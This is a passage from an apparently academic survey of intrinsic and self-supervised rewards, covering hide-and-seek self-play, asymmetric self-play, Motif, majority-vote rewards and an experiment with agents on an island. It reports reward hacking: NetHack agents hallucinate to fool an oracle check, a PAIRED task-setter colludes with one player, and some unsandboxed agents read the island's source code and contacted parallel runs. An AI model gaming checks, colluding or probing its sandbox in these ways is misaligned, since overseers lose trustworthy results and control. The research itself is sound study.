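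Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96 steps the seekers could not move and nobody earned a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At every later step, each hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Each team shared its reward, so a hider gained nothing from hiding well while a teammate was visible. An agent that went too far outside the play area received −10.

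The agents learned with PPO. They observed positions, speeds and sizes instead of images, and only for things in front of them and in their line of sight. The table shows the strategies they developed and roughly when each one appeared.

| Phase | Strategy | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them. | from the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them. | 25 million |
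| 3. Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp against the fort and jump in. | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them. | 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the fort. | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building their fort. | later still |

The reward has no term for boxes or ramps, and the agents saw no demonstrations, so the building and climbing are emergent by the earlier test. The evidence comes from three training runs, in which Baker and colleagues tracked how far the agents moved objects and how many they locked. Hiders also worked together, often each bringing a box to the building site. When defending against surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three 36% more.

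The agents had played about 91 billion steps by the time box surfing appeared. In a timing test, the standard set-up reached ramp defence after 34 hours and 132 million episodes, while runs that used a quarter as much experience in each update never reached it. During training, the part of the program that estimated returns also received information about the whole arena, including what walls hid from the agents. Without this information, agents with the same computing budget did not progress beyond ramp use.

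The number of phases also depended on how varied the arena was. One-against-one games went through all six phases when the walls varied at random, but only two when there were no walls. Without walls, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields.

Later researchers have reproduced the first four phases in a simpler arena with one room to defend. In *AutoDIME* (2022), the hiders' reward falls as seekers learn to chase, rises when hiders build the first barricades, falls when seekers use ramps and rises again when hiders take the ramps inside. A team's reward can fall while both teams are improving, so it does not measure the team's skill.

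### In what sense is this self-supervised?

Baker and colleagues call the autocurriculum "self-supervised", although they decided what counts as winning and acknowledge that "the only supervision given is through the hide-and-seek objective". By the definitions used earlier, the visibility reward is a task reward, not an intrinsic one, because it measures success at the game. The simulator calculates it without a human scorer, but uses lines of sight that an individual agent may not be able to observe.

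The term fits the sequence of tasks better, because nobody told the seekers to practise getting over walls or decided when they were ready to try. That skill became useful once the hiders learned to build forts, and moving the ramps became useful to the hiders once the seekers learned to use them.

The designers still determined much of what was worth learning. They rewarded hiders for staying out of sight, provided boxes that could block the view, gave the hiders time to build, and included ramps that agents could use to get over walls. Competing for speed in an empty field would not have led agents to build forts.

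### Tool use and simulator faults

The designers hoped that agents would use the objects as people might. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted hiding, chasing and fort building, but not box surfing. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last phase.

Box surfing was possible because the simulator let agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. A seeker standing on a box and holding on to it could therefore push itself along and take the box with it.

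*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected behaviour, describes two other exploits. In an early version the arena had no boundary, so hiders picked up a wall and ran away from the seekers for ever, holding it behind them as a shield. Hiders also pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, and the simulator let it pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

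Opponents can sometimes counter an exploit without the designer's help, as the hiders did when they locked the boxes so that seekers could not surf on them. Teams of one or two hiders, though, often ran out of time to lock every box. The seekers could not counter a hider that ran away across an endless plain, so the designers had to add walls and the penalty for leaving the arena. Competition therefore stops an exploit only if the losing side has an action that defeats it and training finds that action.

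Agents can also surprise their designers without exploiting a fault in the simulator. In a variant of the game, seekers earned rewards for collecting food and hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, two hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, and a third helped shut them in with long boxes. This strategy used ordinary pushing and building, and it protected the food very effectively.

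### Comparison with curiosity rewards

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same world on intrinsic reward alone. Most received a count-based bonus for visiting rarely visited states, and the researchers varied what counted as a state. When the state was only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agents moved around a great deal and shifted the boxes often. They moved the boxes less when the state also included the boxes' rotation and speed, and considerably less when it included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. Random network distillation did slightly better than the count-based bonus on this full state.

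The four-legged robot had the same difficulty, learning to push a box only when its bonus excluded its own body. OpenAI concluded from the comparison that competition would be "a more scalable method for generating human-relevant skills" as environments grow.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it made the description of the state more complex but did not compare the two approaches in increasingly complex worlds. It measured how far agents and boxes moved, which does not distinguish a useful structure from a pile. The judgement that hide-and-seek agents behaved more like humans came from watching them. Rewarding agents for staying out of sight also partly picks out the interesting parts of the state, because it makes a box's position matter and its exact speed mostly irrelevant. The designer therefore still makes some of this choice, although Baker and colleagues argue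 that self-play does not require it.

### Small gains on new tasks

Baker and colleagues measured what the agents had learned by training them further on five new tasks. They compared these agents with others that had practised with a count bonus and with others that started from random weights.

| Test | What the agent had to do | Effect of hide-and-seek practice |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Track how many boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than practice with a count bonus |
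| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final result as random weights, but slightly slower |

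The last result is the most surprising, because the hiders had practised building shelters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. On this view, the modest gains on three tests came from better ways of representing the scene.

They also tested agents saved during each of the six phases. Agents from the last phase did 20% better at lock and return than agents from the first, so memory or navigation seems to have improved. On the two construction tasks, agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as those that had gone on to build forts. The first-phase agents were very good at object counting, but later agents lost this ability. General skill therefore did not improve steadily across the phases.

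### Alice sets a goal and Bob tries to reach it

In hide-and-seek, agents set each other tasks only as a side effect of trying to win, but in asymmetric self-play, one agent, called Alice, has the job of setting tasks for another, called Bob. Alice changes the environment, and Bob has to reproduce the result. Alice earns a reward when Bob fails.

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017) introduced the method to supplement training on a target task. It reports results at least as good as those of leading exploration-bonus methods, and better than a count bonus on a task from the strategy game StarCraft. The StarCraft comparison leaves out the episodes spent on self-play, so it does not show that the agent needed less experience overall. The paper also shows theoretically that, in simple environments, optimal agents could move between any two reachable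 states as efficiently as possible.

Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, trained Bob entirely on Alice's goals. Both controlled the same kind of simulated robot arm, and each had a copy of the same table with the same objects. An episode repeated these steps for up to five goals:

1. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps. The arrangement she leaves becomes the goal.
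2. The program ends the episode if she has moved nothing or knocked an object off the table.
3. Bob starts from the arrangement Alice started with and tries to match her goal. Every object has to be within 4 centimetres and about 11 degrees of its target.
4. Alice gets 1 for a valid goal and another 5 if Bob fails. She loses 3 if an object lies outside the area that the arm can reach and the camera can see.

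Bob gets a reward of 1 for each object he puts in place, loses that reward if he moves the object away again, and gets 5 more for completing the goal. Once he fails, his remaining turns count as failures, though Alice continues to set goals.

Bob can achieve every goal Alice sets because she has just achieved it with the same body from the same starting point. A program that picked arrangements at random might generate an impossible goal, such as an unsupported block floating in mid-air. Alice can only leave a block in the air by holding it in her gripper, which Bob can also do.

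Alice's actions also provided a worked solution. Whenever Bob failed, the program trained him to imitate them. It skipped this training for goals he had reached himself, since Alice may have taken a roundabout route.

### What Bob learned

The researchers tested Bob on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking one or two blocks, with goals they had designed and kept out of training. Bob learned all four tasks. Agents trained directly on these tasks made no progress without a curriculum, and the best hand-designed curriculum only taught an agent to push and flip a single block.

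This comparison does not isolate the benefit of Alice's choice of goals, because Bob also had her solutions to copy. When Plappert and colleagues removed the imitation, Bob failed every test task, even though Alice still chose his goals. The results are therefore good evidence for a curriculum combined with self-generated demonstrations, but not for the curriculum alone.

Alice found goals that the researchers had not included in their tests. Alice lifted several blocks at once, and also built a tower, using a joint of the arm to steady it. Bob eventually learned to reproduce such results by imitating Alice.

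A larger version trained on up to ten objects of varied shapes, using 256 GPUs for each policy. Bob could then set a table and solve some simple puzzles with objects that had not appeared in training. Bob still had trouble with rolling balls, curved pieces that fit inside one another, and stacks of more than three blocks.

### How the competition can fail

Two agents can keep beating each other without getting better. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent trained only against an opponent that always plays rock will learn to play paper. The opponent then learns scissors, the agent learns rock, and the cycle starts again. Rewards rise and fall as they do in hide-and-seek, so researchers can't tell a cycle from progress by looking at the reward curve alone.

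Plappert and colleagues had Alice and Bob play against past versions of each other in 20% of games, so that old strategies would remain useful. They also tested agents from different stages of training against one another. With two blocks, later versions of Alice set goals that a given Bob found harder, and later versions of Bob reached more of a given Alice's goals. If the agents had only been cycling through strategies, some later versions would have done worse.

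Alice can also set goals that are hard but not worth learning, because her reward depends on whether Bob fails and not on whether the goal would teach him anything. Suppose he would fail at her best ordinary goal with probability f. She can expect a reward of 1 + 5f from that goal, while an out-of-reach goal at which he always fails gives her 1 − 3 + 5 = 3. The out-of-reach goal gives more once f falls below 0.4. The penalty therefore deters such goals while Bob is weak but no longer does so once he improves enough, if Alice can find one. The rule that one failure forfeits his remaining turns strengthens her incentive. Language models that write search questions for one another can have a similar problem, and *SearchMaster* (2026) tries to prevent questions that only appear to need several steps.

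Adding a third agent can prevent impossible tasks, but two of the agents can then collude. In a method called PAIRED, a task-setter earns the difference between two players' scores. Both players score zero on an impossible task, so the task-setter earns nothing. When the method's designers applied it to a simulated robot, with the task-setter changing the resistance of a joint during the episode, training failed. The task-setter seemed to tell the players apart and make the task easier for the one whose success it was rewarded for. Dharna and colleagues report that the designers never fully established how it told them apart. The players may have begun to visit different states, which would have revealed which of them was playing.

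All these methods also need a suitable environment. Asymmetric self-play requires a simulator that can return every object to its starting position before Bob's turn, which is laborious on a real table. Even if an opponent keeps pushing agents to improve, they can respond only with what the environment contains. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their arena limits the possible strategies and that agents would probably not develop a seventh phase.

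### Evidence since 2025

Competition can replace detailed reward design in some settings. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) rewarded drones for winning races, and they learned to fly at the limits of their hardware, overtake and block. They outperformed drones trained alone on a reward for progress along the course, particularly when there were obstacles. Their skills also transferred more reliably from simulation to real flight. The baseline used a hand-designed reward, so these results are not evidence about curiosity.

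Agents that learn by competing may need help with basic movement. In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026), two simulated humanoids learned to strike, dodge and counter when they were rewarded only for hits and knockdowns. They began with a learned model of how a humanoid moves, which made coherent movements easy to produce. Fighters trained with a more detailed reward, which included facing and approaching the opponent, often stayed close together without landing proper blows.

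The case against curiosity has since weakened. The 2019 comparison covered only count bonuses and random network distillation, and a later planner, CEE-US, handled blocks far better than agents using random network distillation. Belikov takes a middle position, arguing that intrinsic rewards may need to be combined with other objectives, communication between agents and constraints from the environment.

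Prior knowledge may matter more than either kind of reward. *AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both built on pretrained models. The agents saw the arena in first person and revised written playbooks as they went. They soon learned to build shelters and use ramps, which had taken about 25 million and 100 million episodes in 2019. *AgentGarten* cautions that the comparison with 2019 does not give an efficiency ratio, because the new agents started with general knowledge. That knowledge may include descriptions of forts, ramps and even the original experiment, so it is less clear that their strategies emerged from the competition.

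## Rewards that language models supply or generate for themselves

The hide-and-seek agents built on pretrained models began with general knowledge that the 2019 agents lacked. Designers can use the knowledge in a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, in other ways. They can have the model judge which of another agent's experiences are interesting, train the model on a signal computed from its own answers, or let it explore with no reward at all. The results in each case depend heavily on what can correct the model when it is wrong.

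### Turning preferences into a reward

In the computer game NetHack, the player descends through a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects useful items. About 10% to 20% of screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used these messages to build an intrinsic reward in four steps:

1. An ordinary agent trains on the game score, and a program stores the screens from some 10,000 of its episodes.
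2. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, receives two messages at a time and picks the one that suggests better play, or neither.
3. A small network r learns to give each message a number that agrees with these choices.
4. A new agent trains with PPO on that number, either alone or added to a task reward.

The third step treats the difference between two numbers as a probability:

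P(a preferred to b) = e^{r(a)} / (e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)})

If an opening door scores 1 and a bump into a wall scores −1, the network predicts an 88% chance that the door is preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the language model's choices as closely as possible.

An agent could farm this reward by opening and closing one door for ever. The final reward for a message m is therefore

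r_intrinsic = r(m) / N(m)^c

where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode and c is a constant. Messages with a low r(m) earn nothing. With c = 1, a thousand repetitions of a message earn about 7.5 times as much as the first one alone.

This reward is intrinsic but only loosely self-supervised. Although nobody scores the agent's play, Llama 2's developers trained it on text that people wrote and then tuned it to human preferences.

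### Results in NetHack

Agents trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The score-trained agents rushed deeper into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous. Those trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer.

Klissarov and colleagues attribute part of this success to rewards that come before the agent makes progress. A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching a new room, whereas Motif rewards it earlier, for opening the door that leads there. The agent therefore has to link actions to rewards across fewer steps.

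The comparison with the score is imperfect because the stored messages came from agents trained on the score, and the usual prompt gave Llama 2 hints such as maximising the score, killing monsters and collecting gold. When the prompt left out all information about the game, the agents still played well, but not as well as with the hints.

Motif also helped when the task reward was sparse. Agents trained only to reach the third or fourth level of the dungeon never succeeded, even with a bonus from random network distillation, while agents with Motif's reward made considerable progress. On the easier task of reaching the second level, agents with Motif's reward learned faster, but those with random network distillation had a higher final success rate.

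The wording of the prompt influences the reward. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints, a prompt that favoured gold led agents to collect 106% more gold, and one that favoured combat led them to kill 150% more monsters. A prompt that favoured going down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

In NetHack's hardest sparse-reward task, the agent has to find a character called the oracle, who lives more than five levels down. With Motif's reward added to the task reward, agents succeeded about 30% of the time. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched them play, they saw that the agents almost never left the first level.

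The agents had instead learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of steps, for a monster called a yellow mold. They killed it and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters from the game. They then approached a monster without attacking it and tried to survive until it happened to look like the oracle. The program that checks for success reads the screen, so it counted the task as complete.

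By the earlier definition this is reward tampering, because the agent changes the information used to compute the task reward. The flaw in the success check existed without Motif's reward, but agents trained on the task reward alone never found it. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the intrinsic reward gave the agent new abilities that it could use to exploit the task reward. They call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards which lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to unwanted behaviour together.

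Rewording the prompt, with almost no change in meaning, produced agents that went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. A designer could therefore remove or introduce the problem by accident with a small edit to the prompt. Repairing the success check is more dependable. When the check no longer counted successes during a hallucination, Motif's agents still did well, though they succeeded less often.

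### Judging pictures instead of messages

Few environments provide text descriptions of events, so *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) showed GPT-4 pairs of images from an environment and asked which was more interesting. It then trained a reward network on the answers, as in Motif.

SelMo's designers listed the objects separately in the state. This is unnecessary with GPT-4, which can rate a robot opening a drawer as more interesting than one waving its arm.

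An agent that pursued only what GPT-4 found interesting could settle for a fixed set of scenes. SENSEI therefore combines the interest of a state, r_sem, with the disagreement r_dis among an ensemble of forward models:

r = r_sem + b · r_dis

The weight b on disagreement is small in states whose interest is below a moving threshold and larger in states above it. Suppose a bare corner has an interest of 0.2 and a disagreement of 0.8, while a spot beside a key has 0.6 and 0.4. With a fixed weight of 1, both have a reward of 1.0. If b is 0.1 below a threshold of 0.5 and 1 above it, the corner's reward falls to 0.28 and the other spot's stays at 1.0. The agent therefore goes to the key first and experiments once it is there.

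Sancaktar and colleagues tested this in dungeons built from parts of NetHack and with a simulated robot arm at a desk. The learned reward peaked at events such as picking up a key or opening a drawer. They report that agents interacted more with objects during free exploration, and that the models learned this way helped the agents master later tasks quickly.

The pictures shown to GPT-4 came from an agent that had explored with disagreement as its only reward, for 500,000 steps in the dungeons and a million at the desk. The judgement of what is interesting stays fixed after that. If the agent never opens the drawer during this first exploration, GPT-4 has no picture of an open drawer to compare with a closed one.

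### Rewards for confidence and agreement

In Motif and SENSEI, a model evaluates what happens to another agent. Several methods from 2025 instead train a language model on a signal from its own outputs, for example while it solves mathematics problems. These methods are attractive because nobody has to supply the correct answers.

Intuitor rewards confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step gives every possible token a probability. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from uniform and averages over the n tokens of the answer:

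r = (1/n) Σ_i KL( U ‖ p_i )

Here U gives every token the same probability, p_i contains the model's probabilities at step i, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities of 0.25 give a reward of zero. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.62 bits, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.99 bits. The reward doesn't depend on whether the favoured token is correct.

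Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) rewards agreement among a model's own answers. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. Because this needs no answer key, a model can train on the same questions it will be tested on.

Suppose the question is: "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball?" The correct answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind more easily. In ten attempts, a model answers 10 cents six times, 5 cents three times and $1 once. With the group comparison of GRPO, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so training treats the attempts as follows:

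| Answer | Attempts | Training signal with the majority label | Training signal with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 6 | +0.82 | −0.65 |
| 5 cents | 3 | −1.22 | +1.53 |
| $1 | 1 | −1.22 | −0.65 |

Rewarding the majority answer makes the shared mistake more common and the correct answer rarer. Once all ten attempts produce the answer 10 cents, they all earn the same reward, which provides no signal for further change.

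Asking for more attempts does not fix this, because a larger vote improves the label only where the model is already mostly right. If a model chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 independent attempts is right 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, more votes make the label worse, and the majority is right 25% of the time with 11 attempts and 2% with 101.

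### Higher scores without new knowledge

Majority rewards can still raise a test score considerably. For example, a model might attempt a test of 100 questions many times. On 70 of them, its most common answer is correct and appears in 60% of attempts. On the other 30, the correct answer appears in 30% of attempts and a wrong one is more common. The average score is 51. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, the score rises to 70.

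The model has learned to answer more consistently, but its most common answer hasn't changed on any question. Before training, it occasionally gave correct answers to the other 30 questions, and a person with an answer key could have reinforced them. After training, it never gives them. Testers would miss this loss if they used a single score per question, but they would see it if they gave the model many attempts and checked whether any was correct.

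Confidence rewards carry a similar risk, because a model can raise its confidence by writing predictable text. GRPO can also magnify tiny differences in confidence, as it did with the small prediction rewards in Wang's household tasks. Unlike those rewards, which depended on what happened in the environment, a confidence reward depends only on the model itself.

### Problems with an answer that code can check

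Absolute Zero, another method from 2025, restores an outside check on the model's answers. One language model both writes programming problems and solves them. It predicts what a program returns for a given input, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether each solution is correct, so a wrong answer earns no reward even if the model gives it often.

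The model's reward for writing a problem is 1 minus its average success rate at solving it. A problem it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves every time earns nothing. A problem it never solves also earns nothing, so impossible problems go unrewarded, unlike the out-of-reach goals that Alice could set for Bob in asymmetric self-play.

The rule still cannot distinguish problems that teach the model something from problems it can only guess. Suppose a program does a calculation far too long for the model to follow and returns "true" or "false". The model guesses correctly about half the time, so writing such problems earns a reward of about 0.5 however long it trains. This is a version of the noisy television problem in which a computer can predict the output perfectly but the model cannot.

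Running code also limits the method to problems that code can check. Code can confirm that a program sorts a list, but not that an essay is persuasive.

### Varied answers and curiosity

A model that keeps giving the same answers may never find a better one, so researchers have added exploration bonuses to the training of language models. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) discuss two examples in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE) gives each response a bonus for its perplexity, which is high when the model assigned the words low probability. CoVo combines such a bonus with a reward for consistent reasoning.

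A response has a perplexity of 2 if each of its tokens had a probability of 1/2, and 10 if each had a probability of 1/10. A perplexity bonus therefore rewards less probable responses, which is nearly the opposite of what Intuitor's confidence reward does. On its own, the bonus would favour random text, so it needs another reward to keep the answers sensible.

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that such bonuses are not curiosity. The prediction-error rewards discussed earlier measure how well an agent predicts its environment, while perplexity measures how usual the model's own words are. The same objection applies to drawing many varied answers from a model. For them, a curious agent has to meet four conditions:

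- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context, the text that the model can currently take into account.

An agent with open-ended curiosity must also choose for itself what to investigate.

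An agent might have two theories about a new material. Both predict it melts at 300 degrees, but only one predicts it conducts electricity. A curious agent would connect a battery, because heating the material would not distinguish between the theories. An agent that samples varied ideas might also try the battery, but only by luck.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that language models may satisfy the first two conditions by learning within a conversation, since their predictions change as observations accumulate in the context. But they point out that this gives the model no reason to choose informative actions, and that the improvement is lost when the context is cleared. They count SENSEI among the few systems that come close to meeting all four conditions, because it learns a model of its environment and seeks out what that model cannot yet predict.

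The dispute is partly about how to define a word. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper, and its definition follows the tradition he began. Taken literally, that definition would also exclude visit counts and random network distillation, neither of which predicts the effects of actions. The paper's more useful argument is that a bonus for varied words does not ensure that an agent learns anything about the world. The paper proposes tests for such learning, such as checking whether an agent's predictions survive when its context is cleared but not when its stored notes are removed.

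### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave their agents no reward. They put 13 agents each alone on its own copy of a simulated island with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, inside an ordinary coding assistant. The agents received object positions as text and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects.

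Each run lasted 30 hours. Every hour the island returned to its starting state and the agent's context was cleared, but the agent kept its files of notes. Its weights never changed, so these notes were its only way to carry what it had learned from one hour to the next. Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to "continue doing whatever you want to do".

Eight of the 13 agents reached the top of the Spire, the highest point on the island, which required building a way up. Four built towers of at least ten blocks. Others bowled with the rock or used the ring as a basketball hoop. One agent threw its ring into the sea and built a heart of blocks as a memorial. Agent 12 never climbed a platform, but drew a figure, such as a butterfly or a sailboat, on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours.

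Agent 10 recorded a success at juggling two blocks for 50 cycles, then found that the run had lasted only 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. Its program had been catching the blocks almost as soon as it released them. The agent cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. A reward function that counted each catch would have given the faulty program a high score.

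Agents also crossed boundaries that the researchers had taken for granted. In early runs without a sandbox, some read the island's source code or began interacting with parallel runs. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. The researchers isolated the 13 main runs to prevent this.

### The throwing trick

A block thrown straight up from the ground at full speed does not reach the top of the Spire. Six agents discovered that a block thrown mid-jump also gains the jump's speed and flies much higher. One of them tested this by throwing a block while falling, and it peaked lower than one thrown from the ground, as expected.

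Cloos and colleagues had not known that this was possible. Another AI system, OpenAI's Codex, had written the script for the island from their general description and had added the rule without being asked. The agents had found a feature that no person had planned, rather than a fault in the physics.

The agents' notes also contained mistakes. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and advised its later self not to waste time on it. Another agent concluded that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, although the island has no air resistance.

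### Did the time on the island help?

Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four set tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 otherwise identical agents whose notes were empty.

| Task | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
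| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar scores, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | Similar scores, and every tower was taller than 4 blocks |

The twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five. Agents that built more had to create new cubes by throwing the rock hard enough. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one in the first row would appear in about one comparison in 24.

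Deleting passages from the notes gave stronger evidence about the cause. Agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six when its notes didn't mention the rock's effect. Agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire when its notes omitted the throwing trick. Agent 7 built taller towers when its notes no longer included the false claim that blocks had to be thrown into place. The researchers selected these three agents, so the results show that notes can affect performance this much, but not how often they do.

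The experiment did not include agents that spent 30 hours exploring under instructions, such as to test every object systematically. It therefore shows that experience on the island helped, but not that self-chosen activity helped more than assigned practice would have.

### Was it curiosity, and was it play?

The agents had no task, but a file in their workspace said that they were naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring. The main instructions described each agent as "a being living in your world". An agent that explores after being told this may simply be following instructions.

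Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more agents without the character file and with much shorter instructions. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the character description was not essential. But these agents were still prompted by their note templates, which asked them to record techniques and hypotheses, and by messages telling them to carry on.

The description alone was not enough. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 received the full instructions, including the character file, but their activities were much less varied. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents laid out a pattern on the ground. So the underlying model and its coding assistant seem to matter more than the word "curious".

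The claim that the agents played rests on four signs: they made up rules, returned to activities in new forms, treated objects as something else, and pursued goals for their own sake. Language models identified and rated most of these episodes, with instructions not to count talk without action. The researchers say they do not identify the mechanisms behind the behaviour or settle whether the agents enjoyed it. Cloos went further in an interview for ČT24's *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, saying the agents' play shares some causal mechanisms with that of people and animals.

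The Ukrainian news agency UNN reports in *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* that a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but thought the paper does not establish that the models were playing. She wanted more evidence about the cognitive functions behind the behaviour.

Caution is needed because a language model has learned from many descriptions of people playing. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't explain everything, because the agents learned facts about an island that did not exist when the model was trained. This is a good argument that the agents learned, but it doesn't show why they chose to bowl. Bowling and basketball also fail the earlier test for emergent behaviour, since human texts had described both games in detail. The throwing trick is a better candidate, because the agents had to learn by experiment that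 it was possible on this island.

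## Why self-supervised rewards produce unintended strategies, and what prevents them

The agents on the island had no reward, so they had none to exploit. Most other agents in this field earn a reward for something that only stands in for what their designers want. The usual explanation for their unintended strategies has four steps:

1. The designer wants useful exploration but rewards a substitute that a program can calculate, such as prediction error.
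2. The behaviour that earns the most reward can then differ from the behaviour that does best at the task.
3. Training may lead to the unwanted behaviour, or it may get stuck before it reaches a good one.
4. A stronger learner searches more widely and so finds more loopholes.

### How well the argument holds up

Self-supervised rewards are substitutes, but they can be good enough. In many video games, for example, seeking new sights leads to skilled play. How well they work can vary even between mazes of the same kind. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) reports experiments in MultiRoom, a MiniGrid task where the agent must cross several connected rooms to reach a goal. In the smallest maze, agents trained with PPO on the task reward alone found the goal, and agents that also received the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's bonus finished slightly below them. The bonus helped in mazes with three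 and four rooms, but hardly at all with six. Agents kept earning it by turning, so in larger mazes they spent more of their training turning and less crossing rooms. Agents given a modified version of the bonus, designed to follow learning progress, still solved the six-room maze.

The slight loss in the smallest maze suggests that a bonus can make the best policy worse at the task. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, calculate when this happens. In their version of DoorKey, reaching the goal earns 1, and a step spent on a tile the agent has already occupied n times earns a bonus of α/(n + 1). Waiting one step delays the goal reward, which lowers its discounted value by at most 1 − γ. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, waiting on a tile the agent has occupied once earns 0.01 and loses at most 0.005, so the best policy wastes time. With α =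 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting earns at most 0.0025 and loses nearly 0.01, so the best policy goes straight to the goal.

Agents can also fail at the task when the reward favours success, as the agents that reset their own needs did. Such failures weaken the claim that stronger search makes matters worse, because a stronger learner is more likely to find the intended behaviour if that behaviour earns the most. Some evidence still supports the claim, since Motif's agents discovered the false oracle only with the added reward, and the seekers' box surfing took 380 million episodes to appear. Stronger search does harm when a loophole earns more than the intended behaviour, and designers often don't know such a loophole exists until an agent finds it.

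### An alarm that may never ring

In these examples, exploration competes with a task. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett ask in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* whether intrinsic rewards lead to the best exploration when exploring is the only aim. They assume the agent finds the policy with the highest reward, so their analysis excludes failures of learning.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses either inspection or play. If it chooses inspection, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. If it chooses play, it gets no information about the alarm from that choice, but the display stays on. The display shows a digit, which the agent controls with its buttons, and a colour, which changes at random. The agent already knows the rule behind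 both. In either mode, it can tell when the alarm rings.

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by the records of actions and observations that each produces. They count one policy as exploring at least as well as another if a program given only the first policy's records can generate realistic records of the second. The same program must work in every possible world without information about which one the records come from, but the records it is given may be longer than the ones it generates.

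An inspecting agent's records pass this test. The program can produce realistic records of play by copying the alarm signals, choosing the digits and drawing the colours at random. It cannot do the reverse, because records of inspection contain the answer about the alarm. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later, so the program can only guess, and its worst-case error is 1/2. If the agent inspects with probability s, this error is (1 − s)/2.

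The table shows which mode earns the most under each reward.

| Reward | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, over 64 steps or more | Play | The display keeps showing varied symbols |
| Surprisal, discounted | Play | Each new colour adds 1 bit |
| Empowerment, discounted or averaged over time | Play | The agent controls the digit |
| Information gain, discounted | Inspection | The answer comes at once |
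| Information gain, total without discounting | Either | Every policy gains 2 bits |

Over 10,000 steps with the count bonus, an inspecting agent sees almost only zeros and earns about 200, while an agent that plays and always presses the button for the higher digit earns about 340.

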